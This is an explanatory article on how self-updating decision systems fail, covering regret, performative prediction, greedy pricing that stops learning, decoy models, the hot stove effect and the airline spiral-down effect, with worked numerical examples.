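# How AI systems that learn from their own decisions fail, and which failures are inherent to online learning

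## What it means for a system to learn from its own decisions

A self-updating decision system is software that takes an action, observes what follows and adjusts its later decisions. Websites use such systems to pick advertisements, online shops use them to set prices, and some police forces have used them to plan patrols. Because the system's choices help determine the data it learns from, it can fail in ways that a program trained once on a fixed set of examples cannot.

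For example, a website might have two versions of an advertisement and a system that estimates how often visitors click on each. When a visitor arrives, the system shows one version, records whether the visitor clicks, and updates its estimate for that version before the next visitor arrives. Seldin (2026), in the university textbook *Machine Learning*, describes this as a perpetual cycle of acting, observing and analysing, and calls each pass a round. The system may also update after a small batch of visitors instead of after each one. Both are online learning, provided the system keeps learning while it is in use.

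In batch learning, the older arrangement, developers gather training data, fit a model and release it, and the model then stays fixed. Its accuracy guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and deployment alone can break that assumption. In Seldin's example, a model predicts congestion on a network link, operators reroute traffic because of the prediction, and the prediction stops being true. A fixed model can therefore change its surroundings too, but it does not learn from the change unless someone refits it.

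A system can also learn online without influencing its data. For several years Météo-France, the French weather service, has forecast temperature with a program that blends the outputs of several weather models. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) explains that once the true temperature is known, the program gives more weight to the models that did well and less to those that did badly. The program learns continually, but its forecasts don't affect the temperature, as the paper notes in a footnote. Online learning is needed here because conditions change independently of the forecasts. *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that blending methods fitted to past data and then frozen offer no guarantee once conditions shift. Its solution is to add one such frozen model, trained on temperatures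 over India from 2019 to 2022, to an online blend as another forecaster.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern distinguished forecasting social events from forecasting natural ones. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his view that any economic forecast published with authority would alter the activity it was meant to predict. Researchers now call this effect performativity. Decisions made by a lender's software can affect the data in more than one way. If the lender refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If it grants the loan at a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely.

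*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these effects into five loops according to the part of the process that the decision changes, and checks the scheme against 27 papers. In a sampling loop, the decision affects who turns up next, as when people from a group with low admission rates stop applying. An individual loop changes the person, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions. A feature loop changes only the measured characteristics, such as a credit score that rises after a loan is repaid. In an outcome loop, the decision alters the result before anyone observes it, as the higher interest rate does. In a machine-learning-model loop, the decision affects the training data, because the lender gets repayment records only from people who received loans. This loop does not exist if retraining data arrive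 regardless of the decision. Several loops can operate at once. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically, for instance by opening extra credit lines to improve a score. They also found that a loop can reduce a bias as well as reinforce one.

### Partial feedback and exploration

A website that shows a visitor version A cannot observe whether the same visitor would have clicked on B. This is called partial feedback, meaning that the system observes only the result of the action it took. Doctors are in the same position when they give a patient one of several treatments. An investor gets fuller feedback, because the next day's prices are public for every stock, including those the investor did not buy. Usage varies. Seldin calls the doctor's situation limited or "bandit" feedback, after the slot machine, and reserves "partial feedback" for a wider family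 of problems, including that of a seller who learns only whether a buyer accepted a price, and not how much more the buyer would have paid.

Partial feedback matters most for the greedy rule, which always takes the action that looks best on current estimates. When the system sees every action's outcome, it keeps correcting wrong estimates whichever action it takes, but under partial feedback the corrections can stop. Suppose visitors click on A 5% of the time and on B 6% of the time, but the first 50 visitors to see B produce one click, while the first 50 to see A produce three. The greedy rule now shows A. Its estimate for A drifts from 6% towards the true 5%, which is still well above its 2% estimate for B, so it is unlikely ever to show B again, even though B is the better option.

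The remedy is exploration, which means taking an action partly for the information it will yield. Exploring can reduce the reward a system earns in the meantime, and Seldin calculates the loss for a simple plan in which the system tries two actions equally often for a trial period, then commits to the one that has done better. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the actions' average rewards differ by a gap Δ whose size is known in advance, and there are T rounds. Seldin's calculation gives a trial of 4 ln(TΔ²)/Δ² rounds. With 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, the trial lasts about 1,840 rounds and the expected loss over all 10,000 is at most about 112 units of reward, compared with 1,000 for a system that always takes the worse action. If the gap is only 0.05, the trial grows to about 5,150 rounds, because two similar actions take longer to tell apart.

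### Regret

Regret is the standard measure of such losses. It compares what the system earned with what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

Here r_t(a) is the reward that action a would have brought in round t, and a_t is the action the system took in that round. A three-round example with two actions:

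| Round | Reward of A | Reward of B | Action taken | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | A | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | A | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | | 11 |

The best fixed action is A, which earns 15. The system received 11, so its regret is 4, or about 1.33 per round. Regret can be negative because the benchmark is the best fixed action, not the best possible sequence. A system that played B, A, A would have earned 18, for a regret of −3. Under partial feedback, the system records only the 4, 2 and 5 it received, which is not enough to compute its regret, although a mathematician may still be able to prove a limit on it.

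A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round tends to zero or below. Despite the name, its total regret may grow forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If total regret equals the square root of T, for example, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, while the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. One of the weighting rules that Pfitzner and colleagues tested is guaranteed to have regret that grows no faster than the square root of T. Dhanuka and colleagues prove that the regret of their weather blend grows no faster than the logarithm of T, measured against a tougher benchmark, the best fixed mixture of forecasts rather than the best single forecast. Regret figures are comparable only if they use the same benchmark.

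In Seldin's definition, the whole table of rewards exists before the first round, and the system's actions do not alter it. This is reasonable for the weather, but not for systems that change the world they act in. For example, a shop may alternate between full price and discount until its customers learn to wait for the discount. Sales at full price then look poor in the table because the discounts have already changed how customers behave. A shop that had charged full price from the start might have sold plenty. A system can therefore have low regret on the recorded table and still do badly overall.

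### Retraining and stable points

Many organisations retrain their models instead of updating them after every observation. They fit a new model to data gathered while the previous one was deployed, deploy the new one and repeat. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently, which raises their actual watch time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video's watch time is 5 minutes plus half the predicted time. If the first prediction is 0, visitors watch for 5 minutes. The retrained model predicts 5 and the platform observes 7.5; the next model predicts 7.5 and the platform observes 8.75. The predictions approach 10, where they match the actual watch time and further retraining changes nothing.

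A stable point is a model that would not change if it were retrained on its own data. The "half" in the example is the feedback strength, meaning how much a change in the deployed model changes the outcomes on which the next model is trained. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea of a stable point into machine learning, but a related idea had appeared earlier in economics. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a published forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome. Such a forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

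A stable point need not be the best model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data collected under the current model give no reason to change it. In general, those data also contain no information about how a different model would perform once deployed. A lender at a stable point can check from its records whether its default predictions fit its borrowers, but not whether another model, with other interest rates, would have produced borrowers whose behaviour was easier to predict.

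### Four symptoms

Self-updating systems fail in four ways. Learning may stop while decisions are still poor (stalling), or decisions may keep swinging without settling (oscillation). The system may attribute an effect of its own decisions to the outside world (confusion). Or a small initial difference may grow because each decision produces data that favour repeating it (runaway). Pagan and colleagues ran a simulation that shows three of these failures separately. In it, a platform with 1,000 users in two groups recommends one item whenever the predicted chance of a click is above one half, and retrains after each round. The results come from a toy model, so they illustrate mechanisms but are not measurements of any real platform.

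In one version the platform added a user's response to its training data only if it had recommended the item to that user. Its predictions soon became accurate for the keener group but stayed poor for a long time for the other group, because few of that group's members received the recommendation. They eventually improved because noise in the measurements occasionally lifted a user from the other group over the threshold. Without this accidental exploration, or deliberate exploration in its place, learning would have stalled.

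Another version let the recommendation affect the click, raising the chance by 20% when the platform recommended the item and lowering it by 20% when it did not. The model began without bias, but after repeated retraining its errors settled at an overstatement of about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the keener group's interest and a similar understatement for the other group's. It had attributed the effect of its own recommendations to the users' interest, which is an example of confusion. A third version, in which recommendations changed the users' interest, produced a runaway. People who started above the middle of the scale tended to receive the item and grew keener, while people below it tended not to receive it and lost interest, so the population split towards the extremes.

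Traffic forecasts can cause oscillation. When a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and jam it. They switch back after the next forecast, and the route they left fills up again.

These labels describe what an observer sees, not its cause. Research fields have other names for the same or overlapping symptoms: "incomplete learning" in pricing, "cycling" in game theory, and "algorithmic confounding" in recommender systems. One system can show several symptoms at once. A system that has settled down can still be failing, as the confused model in the simulation was at its steady equilibrium.

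### Four answers to "is it inherent?"

A failure can be unavoidable, depend on the rule used, depend on the conditions, or come from an implementation fault, and each classification needs a different kind of evidence. Each of the ten cases that follow ends with one sentence classifying the failure.

Showing that a failure is unavoidable requires a theorem about every possible learning rule in a stated setting, not just evidence that all known rules fail. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) cites such a theorem, which shows that with K actions and T rounds of partial feedback, the worst-case regret of even the best rule grows as √(KT). Some loss during learning is therefore unavoidable in this setting. This may be less serious than it seems, since the best rule's average regret per round still shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the system need not fail permanently.

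A failure is rule-dependent if it follows from one kind of learning rule and disappears under another in the same setting. Establishing this requires showing that the first rule fails and that another does not, and explaining what is lost by switching. The greedy website's failure to move on from version A is rule-dependent, because exploration would fix it, though the site would lose some clicks. Published results are easiest to over-read here, since a theorem about one algorithm does not show that every algorithm fails. For instance, the standard convergence guarantees for plain retraining require the model's influence on its data to be weak. Yet *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any online algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds will converge to a stable point, and Hardt shows that retraining with a suitable penalty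 on large predictions can settle even when the influence is strong.

Some failures are condition-dependent, meaning they appear only when a quantity such as delay, step size, feedback strength or model error passes a threshold. Showing this requires evidence from both sides of the threshold with the same learning rule. In the watch-time example, plain retraining settles at 10 minutes because each prediction raises the outcome by half the predicted value. If it raised the outcome by more than the full predicted value, the predictions would grow without limit. A proof that a condition is sufficient for safety does not show what happens when the condition is violated, because the system may still behave well.

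An implementation fault disappears once the software matches its specification. If the website's logs attach clicks to the wrong advertisement, the estimates will be wrong under any learning rule, so the errors are not evidence about the rule itself. Engineers can establish such a fault by finding the departure from the specification, correcting it without changing the learning rule, and checking that the failure goes away. If the failure persists, it has another cause, which could be the learning rule, the operating conditions or another bug.

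## A pricing algorithm that stops learning too early

Many companies repeatedly estimate from past sales how demand depends on price, then charge the price that would earn the most if the estimate were right. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe this as common practice at companies that price analytically. Their interest came from consumer lending, where a bank quotes a rate on a car loan and the customer accepts or declines. The method is the greedy rule applied to prices, and the pricing literature calls it myopic or certainty-equivalence pricing. A company sees demand only at the prices it charges, so if those prices stop varying, its estimate can stop improving while it is still wrong. Researchers call this incomplete learning.

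### A wrong belief that sales confirm

Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units a day at price p. Its revenue, p(10 − p), is highest at a price of 5, where it sells 5 units and earns 25. The owner mistakenly believes that demand is 6 − 0.4286p, which would make the best price 6/(2 × 0.4286), or 7. The owner charges 7 and sells 3 units, as expected, earning 21.

| Price | Sales the owner expects | Actual sales | Revenue the owner expects | Actual revenue |
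|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.86 | 5 | 19.3 | 25 |
| 6 | 3.43 | 4 | 20.6 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 8 | 2.57 | 2 | 20.6 | 16 |

The believed and true demand lines cross at a price of 7, so sales at that price match the owner's prediction and give the owner no reason to revise the believed line. The shop earns 4 a day less than it could as long as it charges 7.

The same thing can happen at other prices. For any price q between 0 and 10, the demand line with intercept 2(10 − q) and slope −(10 − q)/q makes q the best price and correctly predicts sales at q. For instance, an owner who believes demand is 12 − 1.5p charges 4, sells the expected 6 units and earns 24. Of these self-confirming lines, only the one for q = 5 is the true demand line.

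Random variation in sales could lead the owner to such a belief. Suppose the shop charges 6 for one week and 8 for another, and average daily sales happen to be 3.43 and 2.57 instead of the long-run 4 and 2. A straight line through those two points is 6 − 0.4286p, and the owner starts charging 7. Because 7 is also the average of the two prices already tried, sales at that price cannot correct the owner's error, which is in the slope. In a least-squares fit, which chooses the line with the smallest total squared error, a new observation at the average past price can raise or lower the line but cannot change its slope.

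In practice, random variation in sales at 7 would shift the line a little, so the next price would differ slightly from 7 and the owner would learn something about the slope. The example therefore shows that a wrong belief can be self-confirming, but not that every greedy seller will end up with one. Whether a seller learns enough to correct a wrong belief depends on the setting.

### Proofs that learning can stop

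The first proof concerned a control problem rather than pricing. An operator chooses an input each round to keep a noisy output close to a target, without knowing how strongly the output responds to the input. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor published simulations in which repeated least-squares estimation found the right answer, and they conjectured that it would do so in general. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) disproved this. According to Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, the inputs in Lai and Robbins's counterexample converge to the wrong value, at the edge of the permitted range.

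Harrison and colleagues studied a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct but doesn't know which. Customers arrive one at a time and either buy or leave. In the paper's main example, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and prices can range from 0.5 to 1.5. The best price is 0.78 if the steeper curve is correct and 1.33 if the flatter one is. The seller assigns a probability to the flatter curve, charges the price with the highest expected revenue, and updates the probability by Bayes' rule after each customer.

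The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal at that price is evidence for either curve. The greedy rule selects this price when the seller gives the flatter curve a probability of 0.67. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with straight-line curves, the seller's probability can approach this value but never cross it. If the seller starts at 0.5 and the flatter curve is correct, the probability therefore converges to 0.67, and the seller never becomes sure. If the steeper curve is correct, their formula gives a 50% chance of the same outcome. Otherwise, the seller learns that the steeper curve is correct.

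The loss per customer is modest, since a price of 1 earns 0.50 on average and the best price earns 0.54 or 0.53, depending on the curve. But the loss continues indefinitely. In simulations, the total loss after 500 customers equaled what 27.4 ideally priced customers would bring in, and it was still growing in proportion to the number of customers.

The same rule worked well when Harrison and colleagues used a different pair of curves, both S-shaped. The greedy price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's probability passed 0.54. The curves crossed at 0.95, inside that gap, so the seller never charged the one uninformative price. The seller identified the correct curve quickly, and its total loss stayed below a fixed limit however many customers arrived.

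Having only two candidate curves is artificial, and a more usual model is a straight demand line with unknown height and slope, plus noise, as in den Boer's lecture *Multi-armed bandits in dynamic pricing* (2016). For linear demand, den Boer and Zwart (2014) show in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using CVP* that a greedy seller may never learn the best price. They attribute this to greedy pricing's emphasis on immediate revenue at the expense of information. Electricity companies that pay customers to cut their consumption face a similar risk. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) includes a numerical example in which a utility sets its payments greedily and settles on incorrect estimates as a result.

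Keskin and Zeevi show that the edge of the permitted range, which mattered in the 1982 counterexample, is not essential to this failure. In their basic model, each response equals θx plus noise, where the decision-maker chooses x and θ is unknown. At x = 0 the response is only noise, so it gives no information about θ. One of their pricing examples has the same structure. Demand is proportional to 1/p^θ, where p is the price, and x is the logarithm of p. At a price of 1, x is 0 and every value of θ predicts the same sales.

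Keskin and Zeevi ran a simulation in which θ was 2.5 and a rule set x to 1 less than the current estimate of θ. As the estimate drifts toward 1, x approaches 0 and each observation carries less information, so the estimate moves less and x stays close to 0. If the estimate reaches 1, x becomes 0 and the estimate stops changing. Of 2,000 simulated runs, 20% ended up at this wrong value, and the same runs were still there when Keskin and Zeevi extended the simulation from 10,000 rounds to 30,000.

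Keskin and Zeevi prove that only two outcomes are possible in this model when θ is constant. If the running total of x² grows without limit, the estimate converges to the truth. If the total levels off, the estimate converges to the uninformative value. The second outcome has a positive probability unless the decision-maker knows enough in advance to exclude the uninformative value from the possible estimates, in which case learning is certain to succeed.

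Changes in the outside world corrected the system's error in only some of the simulations. When θ cycled slowly between 2.5 and 4.5, the failure rate remained 20%. When θ followed a random walk, the rate rose to about 45%, because θ kept returning towards the uninformative value. When θ drifted steadily away from that value, more than 96% of runs tracked it.

A system can also fail to learn about an action because it never takes it. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) describes a controller with two inputs that initially estimates that the second has no effect. Using an input is penalized, so the greedy rule leaves the second at zero and the controller never learns that it works. Adaptive flight controllers can have a related problem when they keep the aircraft so steady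 that the measurements contain little information about how it responds.

Stopping early is sometimes the right choice. Harrison and colleagues recount that in 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who plans optimally and values money now more than later. Even this seller may never identify the best price, since further experiments can cost more than their discounted benefit. The greedy rule differs because it gives no weight to what the seller would learn from a price.

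### Decoys: a general test for the greedy rule

Each of these proofs covers one family of curves. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give a test that covers many families at once. In their basic setting, a system has K actions and a finite list of candidate reward functions, including the true one. Each function assigns an average reward to every action. The system starts with some initial data. In each round, it finds the candidate with the smallest squared error on the data so far, takes the best action under that candidate, and adds the noisy result to its data.

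A decoy is a candidate function that gives the wrong best action but the correct average reward for that action. In the shop example, 6 − 0.4286p is a decoy for 10 − p because its best price is wrong but its revenue at that price is correct. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if it has no decoys. Equivalently, learning the exact average reward of any inferior action is enough to show that it is inferior.

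The earlier advertising example, with click rates of 5% for A and 6% for B, would be self-identifiable if the website's operators knew that the two rates added up to 11%. By showing A many times, they would learn that its rate is 5% and could calculate that B's is 6%. Without knowing the total, they couldn't tell from A's rate whether B is better or worse.

The theorem has two halves:

- If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy rule's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t), whatever the initial data. Here T₀ is the number of initial observations, and Γ is the smallest difference between the true function and another candidate at any action where they disagree.
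- If the true function has a decoy and the initial data consist of one observation per action, there is a positive probability that the greedy rule takes the decoy's best action in every later round. Expected regret then grows in proportion to t.

To prove the first half, Slivkins and colleagues consider an inferior action that the system has taken many times. Its average observed reward is close to its true value, so any candidate that gives it a different value fits the data worse than the true function. The best-fitting candidate must therefore give the action its correct value. In a self-identifiable problem, the action is inferior under every candidate that gives it the correct value, so the greedy rule cannot choose it again.

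The second half depends on two unlucky events. The initial observations of all the other actions must fall close to the decoy's values, and the running average for the decoy's best action must stay close to its true value from then on. If both happen, the decoy always fits best, and the system keeps taking the same action. The events are independent because they involve different observations, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both happen.

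The paper's general lower bound for that probability is e raised to the power −O(K/Γ²), with Γ now measured from the decoy. For ten actions and a gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so the bound is negligible. The actual probability may also be very small, but it can be much larger than the bound.

Suppose the shop owner considers only the two demand lines 10 − p and 6 − 0.4286p, and sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Both lines give the same sales at a price of 7, so only sales at 5 can distinguish them. After a single trial day at 5, there is a 28% chance that sales will be closer to the wrong line's 3.86 than to the true 5. If that happens, the owner switches to 7 permanently. With 25 trial days, the chance of this error falls to about 0.2%. Enough initial data can therefore make the failure rare, but not impossible.

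Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all problems in several standard families, including those with linear, quadratic and other polynomial rewards. Almost all Lipschitz problems, where the only assumption is that similar actions have similar rewards, also have decoys. For a finite set of actions and infinitely many candidate functions, they prove a version of the theorem with a margin of error, which leaves some borderline cases undecided. In that version, the best-fitting function may keep changing while the chosen action stays the same, so a system may be stuck even while it is still updating its parameters.

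Under this theorem, the greedy rule's successes are due mostly to the problem, because any algorithm succeeds on a self-identifiable problem so long as it stops taking actions that it has confidently identified as inferior. The result also applies beyond pricing to any system that acts greedily on a fitted model. A company that retrains a language model only on users' reactions to that model's own answers is close to this position, since it collects no reactions to the answers the model didn't give.

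### The hot stove effect

A decoy always underestimates the best action. It gives the correct value for some inferior action and ranks that action first, so the value it gives the best action must be lower still. In the shop, the owner thinks that a price of 5 would earn 19.3 when it would earn 25. Under the greedy rule, overestimates tend not to last, because the system takes the overrated action and observes the actual result, but an underestimate can last indefinitely, because it makes the system less likely to take the action that would correct it.

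Jerker Denrell and James March described this asymmetry in human and organisational learning in 2001 and named it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose each meal at a restaurant is equally likely to deserve 2 or 8 out of 10, for an average of 5. Diners whose first meal was a 2 never return, while those who had an 8 come back once and average the two meals. Half the diners then rate the restaurant 2, a quarter rate it 5 and a quarter rate it 8. Their average rating is 4.25, below the true average of 5, although every meal was a fair sample.

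The effect is strongest for options with variable results, since these produce more bad first impressions. People who learn this way can appear to dislike risk when they have only stopped collecting evidence. Reports from other people can correct the error, because they supply feedback on options the learner has stopped choosing.

### Varying the price, and variation that comes free

The most direct remedy is to vary prices deliberately. Den Boer and Zwart's method charges the greedy price unless it falls within a slowly shrinking interval around the average of past prices. An earlier method by Keskin and Zeevi (2014), as described in *OMGPT* (2025), adds a small perturbation whenever the greedy price stays too close to the historical average. For a seller with several products, Huh, Kim and Lin's *Bayesian Dithering for Learning* (2019) chooses prices at random near the greedy price. All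 three methods make the seller observe sales at different prices, which it needs to estimate the slope of demand.

Small experiments near the best price are cheap. In the shop example, a price that differs from 5 by d earns 25 − d² a day, so being off by 0.5 costs 0.25 a day and being off by 0.1 costs only 0.01. Larger squared deviations also let the owner estimate the slope more precisely. If the squared deviations add up to J over T days, the experiments cost about J, and the squared error in the estimated best price is roughly proportional to 1/J. That error costs something like T/J over the whole period. Ignoring constants, the total J + T/J is smallest when J = √T, so the loss is on the order of √T. Over 10,000 days this might be a few hundred, compared with 40,000 for a shop stuck at 7.

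For the seller with two candidate curves, Harrison and colleagues tested two changes to the greedy rule. The first prohibits prices close to the point where the curves cross. Prohibiting prices within 0.05 of that point limited the loss after 10,000 customers to the ideal revenue from 39.6 customers, and widening the margin to 0.20 reduced it to the revenue from 6.9. The second change charges a fixed experimental price whenever the seller's probability gets close to 0.67. With the best settings, this lost the equivalent of 4.1 customers' revenue over 2,000 customers. Both methods kept losses low, but they require the seller to know where the curves cross, and a seller with many possible curves would have no such point to avoid.

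Keskin and Zeevi propose a remedy without deliberate experiments. Their system estimates θ from recent observations only, and it adjusts how far back it looks. When x has been close to 0 for a while, the recent data contain so little information that the estimate becomes erratic, which pushes x away from 0 again. If the system used all its observations, the older ones would keep the estimate stable. Keskin and Zeevi prove that their method avoids incomplete learning both when θ is constant and when it changes slowly.

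Sometimes outside conditions provide the necessary variation in price. Suppose the shop's cost per unit is zero on some days and 2 on others. Acting on the wrong belief, the owner tries to maximise profit by charging 7 on zero-cost days and 8 on the others. At 8 the owner expects to sell 2.57 units but sells only 2 on average, which reveals the error without any experiment.

Bandit researchers call this kind of information, which the system sees before it acts, the context. Slivkins and colleagues show that when rewards are linear in the context and the contexts for each action vary enough, the problem has no decoys and the greedy rule succeeds. Even slight variation around a single context can be enough, although the published guarantees weaken as the variation shrinks. If the contexts vary in too few respects, decoys can reappear. Under the weaker Lipschitz assumption, decoys are common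 even with contexts, because an observation in one situation gives little information about distant ones.

This may help explain why greedy systems often do better in practice than the theory of simple bandits suggests. Slivkins and colleagues cite large-scale experiments, published by Bietti and co-authors in 2021, in which exploration was needed in some settings and the greedy rule performed well in others. A company with varied customers could reasonably test a greedy system before adding exploration, but good results on one set of problems don't rule out a decoy in another.

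### Some exploration cost is unavoidable

For a large class of problems, no learning rule can avoid the cost of exploration. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985 for actions whose rewards are unrelated, so that taking one action reveals nothing about the others. Their bound applies to any rule that does reasonably well on every such problem, in the sense that its regret always grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number of rounds, T. For these rules,

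$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{D_a}$$

Here Δₐ is the average reward lost each time the system takes inferior action a instead of the best one. Dₐ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two actions' reward distributions, which measures how easily observed rewards distinguish them. In the long run, the system must take each inferior action at least about (ln T)/Dₐ times.

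For the website with click rates of 5% and 6%, D is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.06) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.94), or about 0.00094. Over a million visitors, the bound corresponds to showing the worse advertisement about 14,700 times and losing about 147 clicks. Over ten million visitors, it rises to only about 17,200 showings. These figures are approximate because the theorem describes what happens as T tends to infinity.

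The regret is unavoidable because a rule that shows A much less often than this would collect too few observations to reliably distinguish A's true rate from one slightly above 6%. If A's rate were that high, A would be the better advertisement, but the rule would still often show A too rarely, and its regret would be far larger. A rule that always shows B has no regret when B is better but very high regret when A is better, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

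The 1985 bound is specific to each problem, unlike the worst-case √(KT) bound, and it depends on the actions being unrelated. Harrison and colleagues' modified sellers can keep their total loss below a constant because every price except the crossing point, including the price that earns the most, helps to distinguish the two curves. Knowing how actions are related can therefore reduce the loss from exploration, and sometimes remove the need to explore.

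Whether incomplete learning occurs in pricing depends on the seller's pricing rule. A greedy seller, who always charges the price that currently looks best, can settle permanently on a wrong price. Sellers who keep varying their prices would find the right one, but they would lose some revenue in the process.

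## Airline seat control: forecasts lowered by the system's own decisions

An airline's seat-control system can keep changing its decisions and make them less profitable with each update, whereas a greedy seller gets stuck because its prices stop varying. Airlines sell seats on the same flight at several fares, and the system decides how many to hold back for passengers who will pay more. It forecasts high-fare demand from past high-fare sales. But some passengers who would pay the high fare buy the cheap one when it is available, so releasing more cheap seats lowers high-fare sales. That lowers the next forecast, and the system then releases even more cheap seats. Practitioners had noticed the problem by 2001, and Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed it mathematically in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

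### How the system reserves seats

The standard rule for two fares dates from 1972 and carries the name of its author, Littlewood. Suppose the high fare is f₁ and the discount fare is f₂. A discount sale brings in f₂ for certain, while a seat held back brings in f₁ only if a high-fare passenger turns up to take it. The airline should therefore keep holding back seats as long as f₁ times the chance of filling the next one exceeds f₂. The resulting number of reserved seats, called the protection level, is the value ℓ for which

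$$P(D \le \ell) = 1 - \frac{f_2}{f_1}$$

where D is high-fare demand. If the fares are 200 and 100, the right-hand side is one half, so the airline reserves the median of its demand forecast. If the discount fare is 70% of the high fare, it reserves fewer seats, a number that demand will exceed about 70% of the time.

This rule is correct when each passenger wants only one of the two fares and the discount passengers book first, according to a conference summary of the same research, also titled *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004). Under these conditions, high-fare demand does not depend on the airline's decisions, and the airline can estimate it by counting high-fare passengers. After each departure, the airline adds the count to its records, revises its forecast and applies the rule to the next flight.

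Kleywegt and colleagues point out that "demand for high-fare tickets" is not a well-defined quantity when passengers are flexible. The number of people who ask for a high-fare ticket depends on how many cheap ones the airline has released.

### From 60 reserved seats to none

For example, an airline has a plane with 100 seats, fares of 100 and 200, and 80 customers who would all pay 200 but take the 100 fare if they can. Each time, it reserves as many seats for the 200 fare as it last sold at that fare. It starts by reserving 60, which leaves 40 seats at the 100 fare. The first 40 customers buy those, and the other 40 pay 200.

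| Flight | Seats reserved | Discount sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 8,000 |

Reserving all 100 seats would have earned 16,000 on every flight. If the airline had started there, however, it would have sold 80 high-fare tickets, reserved 80 seats on the next flight, sold 60, and continued down until it reserved none.

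A forecast of zero is stable, because when every seat is open at 100, nobody pays 200, as the airline expects. This is a case of confusion, because the airline has mistaken the effect of its own discount seats for a lack of passengers willing to pay more.

### The formal result and its conditions

Cooper and colleagues' theorems describe a long series of identical flights. The number the airline records on each flight depends on the current protection level. The airline uses its records to make a forecast, then applies Littlewood's rule to the forecast to set the next protection level. The theorems assume that if the distribution of recorded numbers converges, the forecast converges to the same distribution. They then give conditions under which the protection level converges, in many cases downward.

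Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a master's thesis, restates the main propositions. One covers a flight on which every customer is flexible, demand is the same each time, and the airline records everyone who asks for a ticket, including those it turns away. Its forecast is simply the distribution of all past records. The outcome depends on how demand compares with capacity:

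- If demand is below capacity, the protection level never rises and reaches zero after a finite number of flights.
- If demand equals capacity, a protection level between zero and capacity stays where it started.
- If demand is above capacity, a positive protection level rises until it equals demand. With 120 customers in the example above, reserving 60 seats leaves 80 people asking for the high fare, so the airline reserves 80 next time, then 100, then 120.

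A long memory slows the decline but does not prevent it. Eijken gives an example with 60 seats, 50 flexible customers and fares of 400 and 100, in which Littlewood's rule sets the number of reserved seats to the upper quartile of past records. The airline starts by reserving all 60 seats, which is the best level, and earns 20,000. Revenue drops to 17,000 on the second flight, 14,000 on the fifth and 11,000 on the seventeenth, and reaches its minimum of 5,000 on flight 257. Each step down takes about four times as long as the one before, because the upper quartile falls to a new figure only when three quarters of all the records are at or below it.

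When demand is random, the fares matter too. Suppose the number recorded varies around the current protection level L with a known standard deviation σ, and the airline fits a bell curve to its records by averaging them. The expected level after flight k is then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] = L_{k-1} + \frac{\sigma z}{k}$$

where z is the point on the standard bell curve that corresponds to 1 − f₂/f₁. If the discount fare is more than half the high fare, z is negative, so every update subtracts something. The steps shrink, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, and the protection level falls without limit, with probability 1. For a discount fare at 70% of the high fare and σ = 10, the expected fall is about 15 seats after 10 flights, 27 after 100 and 39 after 1,000. If the discount fare is less than half the high fare, the level climbs instead, and at exactly half it settles at a random value.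 With an exponential distribution in place of the bell curve, the decline begins when the discount fare exceeds 1/e of the high fare, or about 37%.

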